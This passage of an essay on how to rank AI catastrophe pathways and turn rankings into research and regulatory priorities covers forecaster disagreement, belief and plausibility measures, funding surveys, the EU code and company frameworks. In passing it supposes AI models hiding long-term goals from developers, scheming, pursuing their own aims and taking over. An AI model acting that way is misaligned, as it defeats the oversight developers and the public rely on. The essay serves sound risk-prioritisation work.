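The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of how the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, but sceptics doubted that such arguments could predict the future. A disagreement about what counts as good evidence is difficult to settle with more evidence. It could also affect how people rank the risks, as well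 as their estimates of the total risk, because someone who distrusts long arguments will probably lower their estimates for scheming and gradual disempowerment more than for cyberattacks.

Part of the disagreement was about definitions. The study counted extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous but permanently powerless wouldn't qualify. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. This question changed both the outcomes and the time horizon, so it's unclear which change brought the groups closer.

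The disagreement about facts may also matter less for decisions than it seems. One sceptic wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk. Another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. If most sceptics shared these views, the two groups might support similar policies.

The lack of movement wasn't unusual. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months. The organisers rewarded them for sharing their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and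 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which forecasters of AI catastrophe can't do.

The institute called its original report an exploration of the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. The subtitle of the later article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025), mentions only its "limits". That seems fair as a judgement of how well adversarial collaboration changes minds, but the method was more successful at finding out what the participants disagreed about.

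### A crux about pathways

The 2023 study covered the total risk from AI, so it can't show why people rank the pathways differently. But the same procedure would work for conditional shares.

In an invented example, X thinks there is a 0.7 chance that takeover would be the cause of an AI catastrophe, and Y thinks the chance is 0.3. They agree to watch whether independent auditors discover before 2030 that a widely used model has hidden a long-term goal from its developers. X gives this a probability of 0.5 and Y gives it 0.2.

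| Takeover's conditional share (invented figures) | X | Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| If auditors make the finding | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| If they don't | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.375 |

Both sets of beliefs are consistent. For X, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.7, and for Y, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.225 is 0.3. The expected gap also depends on the probability of the finding, which X and Y disagree about. With the average of their probabilities, 0.35, the expected gap is 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.375, or about 0.31, so the question should close roughly a fifth of the original gap. The choice of probability doesn't matter much here, since the expected gap would be 0.29 with X's and 0.34 with Y's.

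The finding would affect the ranking more than the average suggests. If auditors make the finding, the share Y assigns to takeover rises above one half, and both people agree that takeover is the most likely cause. If they don't, the gap hardly changes and X still puts takeover first. Y changes their mind much more in the first case than in the second, because Y didn't expect the auditors to find anything.

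X and Y would still have to agree on what counts as a hidden long-term goal, and they would need other questions for the remaining pathways. If they lower the share they assign to takeover, they have to raise another pathway's share, and they might disagree about whether that should be misuse or gradual disempowerment. The procedure also works best for pathways where a clear finding is possible within a few years, which is probably not the case for gradual disempowerment.

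### Belief and plausibility

Some people give the same probability for very different reasons. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in forecasts of AI catastrophe.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so its plausibility is 4/6. If you estimate from the sides you have seen, its probability is 1/3.

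Lohn proposes that experts describe a risk with three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that it will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is 1 − N, or everything the evidence doesn't rule out. He calculates the probability as C divided by C + N, which leaves out I.

| Certainty for, certainty against, ignorance (invented figures) | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
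|---|---|---|---|
| [0.09, 0.81, 0.10] | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| [0.01, 0.09, 0.90] | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Suppose an expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% for both misuse and gradual disempowerment. A survey that asked only for probabilities would show a tie. But the expert thinks there is good evidence that a misuse catastrophe won't happen, and admits to knowing almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, so new evidence could change the disempowerment estimate far more easily than the misuse estimate.

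Lohn applies the same idea to the institute's two groups, whose starting estimates of 0.001 and 0.25 differ by a factor of 250. Sceptics with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and concerned participants with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would have those probabilities but the same belief in catastrophe. They would disagree only about the case against it and about how much they don't know. This example shows only what is mathematically possible, since nobody asked the groups for these numbers. Lohn thinks the groups' comments suggest that their beliefs did differ. He notes that Rosenberg and colleagues have since called for giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including this one.

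Critics of such measures object that there is no agreed way to combine them. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are ignorant about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If both are instead certain that the remainder means no catastrophe, two standard methods give different results: 4.2% under Dempster's rule and 3% under Yager's rule. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming and, citing the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, that some combinations lead to paradoxes.

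Dempster's rule for combining beliefs could badly distort a ranking when experts conflict. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the next AI catastrophe will be a takeover, another is 99% certain that it will be misuse, and each gives war the remaining 1%. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting beliefs and rescales what is left. War is the only cause both experts allow, so the rule makes it 100% certain, although each thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief in war of 0.0001, which better reflects how little the two agree on.

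Converting the three numbers into a probability is another problem, because the result depends on how the analyst treats the unknown part. The two rows in the table are tied if the analyst ignores it, but have probabilities of 14% and 46% if the analyst splits it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe. People also cannot always treat belief and plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a probability, a point for which Lohn cites Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the approach. However, Pearl thinks the two terms are a good match for how people summarise evidence.

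Keeping probabilities also has practical advantages. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told 80,000 Hours that people in policy debates usually assume a risk is big enough to matter without stating what they believe at the start. A probability makes that view explicit, and forecasters have had much more practice with probabilities than with belief and plausibility. Deciding where to spend money also requires a way to weigh outcomes against each other, which a range from 0.01 to 0.91 doesn't provide. Lohn advises continuing to ask for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

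Those extra questions seem worth asking about each pathway, but ranking by plausibility alone would be a mistake. Someone who knew nothing about the pathways would give each one a plausibility of 1, so the least studied dangers would tend to rank highest.

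## How rankings turn into priorities for research and regulation

Even if experts agreed on which pathway is most dangerous, a funder wouldn't know where to spend the next million dollars. That depends on marginal risk reduction, the expected harm the extra money would remove. This may be small for a very dangerous pathway if nobody knows how to make progress on it, or if many people are already working on it.

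### Why the largest risk need not get the most effort

Funders often consider a problem's tractability and neglectedness as well as its size. Tractability is how much of the problem a given amount of effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort other people are putting in. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first researchers to study a danger can take the most promising projects, and later researchers have to choose from what is left.

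Suppose progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. One more researcher then adds about ten times as much to a field of 50 people as to a field of 500. If AI takeover caused five times as much expected harm as AI-enabled coups but had ten times as many researchers, and the two were otherwise equally tractable, the next researcher would do about twice as much good by working on coups. Davidson makes this kind of argument for working on coups, which he considers much more neglected than takeover.

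Returns don't always diminish, though. A field may be empty because nobody who tried it made progress. Some projects achieve little until they are nearly complete. If a company keeps copies of a model in ten data centres and secures nine of them, a thief can still steal the model from the tenth, so the last part of the security budget may do the most good.

Some measures help against several pathways at once. In the invented example from the start, the expected harm was 0.10 for takeover, 0.075 for gradual disempowerment and 0.01 for misuse. A programme that removes 3% of the harm from takeover alone reduces the total expected harm by 0.003. A programme that removes 2% from each of the three reduces it by 0.0037, so it is the better choice even though it does less about takeover, the largest risk. Monitoring of AI agents might be such a measure, because it can catch both an agent that a criminal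 has hijacked and one pursuing its own aims.

A technique's value also depends on its side effects. If it removes 3% of the harm from takeover but increases the harm from misuse by 20%, its net value falls from 0.003 to 0.001. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques risk this kind of trade-off.

### When several risks could each be fatal

Some writers on AI safety consider ranking pointless when more than one danger could kill everyone. They argue that humanity can't learn from an extinction and divide its effort better next time, so somebody has to deal with every significant danger, whatever its rank.

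This is a good argument against ignoring any such danger, but it doesn't help anyone divide a limited budget. Suppose ten research teams face two independent dangers, either of which would cause extinction. The larger has a 30% chance of happening, and each team that works on it removes 10% of the remaining risk. The smaller has a 10% chance, and each team that works on it removes 20% of the remaining risk.

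| Teams on the larger danger | Teams on the smaller danger | Chance of surviving both (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 81.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 79.6% |
| 0 | 10 | 69.2% |

The best division gives two teams to the smaller danger, so ignoring that danger would be a mistake, but an even split does worse than ignoring it. Both dangers are significant in every row, so knowing that they are significant isn't enough to choose the second row.

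The result also depends heavily on how tractable each danger is. If each team could remove only 1% of the larger danger instead of 10%, the best division would reverse, with two teams on the larger danger and eight on the smaller.

Ranking matters less where people can act on all the dangers at once. A legislature can require developers to meet a minimum standard for each danger without deciding which is worst. But the regulator that enforces those standards will still have a limited number of inspectors, so it will need to rank the dangers to decide what to inspect first.

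### What researchers think more money could achieve

Most people who rank AI risks don't estimate tractability. Unlike the Delphi study, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked about a specific sum of money. The survey, conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, covered 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers invited between December 2024 and February 2025, 53 rated at least one area.

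Respondents chose areas they knew and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving an area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The table gives the top five areas and one that scored much lower.

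| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
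| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 (calculated) |

Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, got the same importance rating as tests for deception. It scored far lower overall because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for this kind of security work. A foundation with $10 million and a government with $1 billion could therefore agree with every rating and still fund different projects.

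According to *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, the most cost-effective priorities in AI security were shared resources and procedures that the field lacks. Many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out, and often needed governments or large institutions to act.

The order of the top five areas in the IAPS survey means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average would have fallen from 5.00 to 4.50, dropping it from first to joint fourth. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many.

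The wording probably also favoured tests and monitoring, which account for most of the top 15 areas. Two years is long enough to build a good test for scheming but may be too short to learn how to prevent it. The importance statement also assumed that somebody would apply the solutions, but a test that reveals a danger reduces the risk only if a company or government acts on the result.

The survey doesn't show which pathway deserves the most money. Of its top five areas, two mainly concern misuse, two mainly concern misaligned systems, and one, forecasting new abilities, is useful for both. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out research on governance and society, so most work on coups and gradual disempowerment could not appear. IAPS later cited the survey in its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research. A reader of that advice could easily mistake the survey's ranking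 of technical projects for a ranking of all useful work on AI risk.

Spending is just as hard to sort by pathway. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents on real-world tasks. It also planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of safety research. Neither sum belongs to a single pathway, since the same benchmark can measure abilities that an agent could use to help a criminal or to pursue its own goals.

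### What regulators and companies track

Official lists of risks are another sign of what institutions consider important. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models always have to assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents.

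In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework that covers the same four areas. OpenAI wrote the framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, including the EU code, so the match isn't independent evidence about which risks are largest. Google DeepMind's technical plan, by Shah and colleagues, is a more useful comparison because it gives its own reasons for what it leaves out.

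| Pathway | EU code | OpenAI's May 2026 announcement | Google DeepMind's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Loss of control | Loss of control | Misalignment |
| Unreliable alignment work | No separate item | Not named | No separate item |
| Misuse | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation | Misuse |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | "Concentration of power" is an example of a further risk | Not named | Covered only in part |
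| AI-worsened war | No separate item | Not named | No separate item |
| Gradual disempowerment | No separate item | Not named | Set aside as a structural risk |

The EU code addresses seizures of power to some extent. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* tells developers to look for risks beyond the four it specifies, including concentration of power and risks to democratic processes. Developers must assess the four specified risks in every case, but each developer has to judge whether its own model poses any of the others.

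Gradual disempowerment fits the code less well because the code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model". A country could hand its economy and civil service to AI while every individual model still had a working off switch. The definition is loose even for misaligned systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that neither the EU code nor California's Senate Bill 53 defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Two companies could both report that they assess it, yet test for different things.

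A list can leave out a pathway for several reasons, and only some of them concern the pathway's importance. DeepMind, for example, sets mistakes aside largely because it judges that danger to matter less.

Other dangers are missing because they are hard to measure. OpenAI uses its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, to decide what safeguards a model needs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI could therefore believe a danger is likely and severe but not track it, because nobody has found a way to measure it. The *Preparedness Framework* puts some possible severe dangers into "Research Categories", which the company studies further before tracking them.

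DeepMind leaves out structural risks mainly because it doesn't see them as a developer's job. That reason seems right for gradual disempowerment. A company can test whether its model helps with a cyberattack, but not whether a government will still need its citizens' taxes in 20 years. A finance ministry could at least track how much of its revenue comes from taxes on wages.

Politics and law also influence the lists. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the drafters of the EU code changed their minds about which systemic risks to include, and that early drafts listed infringements of fundamental rights. The chairs who led the drafting describe difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The final four risks therefore result partly from negotiation.

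The absence of gradual disempowerment from these lists is therefore very weak evidence that it matters less. The omission could still affect how much work people do on it, because companies hire staff to assess the risks they have to report on. The lists may also change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

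### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argues that the problems everyone can see may be the wrong ones to work on. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they can see remains unsolved, but they may well release one with problems they don't know about.

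On this view, solving a visible problem can do harm because it removes a reason for leaders to wait, so powerful AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time for the hidden problems. Dai thinks work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. He would rather people made hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them because leaders would then have a reason to wait for a solution.

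Dai's argument favours moving effort away from some kinds of misuse. His examples of visible problems include an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request, which most AI companies would want to fix before a release. A reader who had recently been studying such threats replied that the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about them. Dai's hidden problems, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), include the concentration of power in an economy run by AI and the risk that AI may be too poor at philosophy to do safety research well, which could make alignment work unreliable.

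Critics reply that leaders don't wait for even visible problems to be fixed. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok. Another doubted that Anthropic would delay a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was poor. If Anthropic wouldn't, improving that document would make the model safer without bringing its release forward. Dai answered that his argument still applies to any problem that would delay a release.

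The disagreement is therefore partly about how often companies would delay a release until a visible problem is solved. Suppose a visible problem adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if a company releases its AI anyway, and each year of research before release takes 3 points off the risk from a hidden problem. If the company would have waited two years for a solution, solving the visible problem now means two fewer years of research on the hidden one before release, which adds 6 points. If the company would have released the AI anyway, solving the visible problem removes 5 points. With these invented numbers, solving the visible problem raises the risk on average if the chance that the company would have waited is above 5/11, about 45%.

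Events in 2026 give Dai's premise some support. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that the Astra model might have reached the company's highest level of hacking danger. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. So a visible danger can delay AI development, at least after a serious incident. But two weeks is a short time for research on hidden problems, and the case doesn't show that companies would wait years for a solution.

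OpenAI also said that it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. Better monitoring might reveal problems that nobody has noticed. Dai attributes a similar reply to Christiano, that people sometimes have to solve a visible problem to learn how to solve a less visible one. One commenter worried instead that progress on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example. The two replies suggest judging projects individually, since monitoring that exposes new failures is very different from training that removes only the failures people notice.

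Obscurity is also a poor guide to importance. Another commenter argued that many hidden problems may have been neglected for good reason, and that visible problems may have drawn attention because they matter. Gradual disempowerment, for example, is hard to judge because some readers of Kulveit and colleagues' paper find the danger obvious, while others think it disappears once alignment succeeds.

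Dai's argument also affects how campaigners should make the case for slowing AI development. He criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns the public about AI, for focusing too much on takeover by misaligned systems. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, politicians would see no more reason for caution, even if AI could still help a small group seize power. Campaigners who rank takeover first may still lead with it because it is easier to explain than other risks, but they would be wise to mention those risks before such an announcement.
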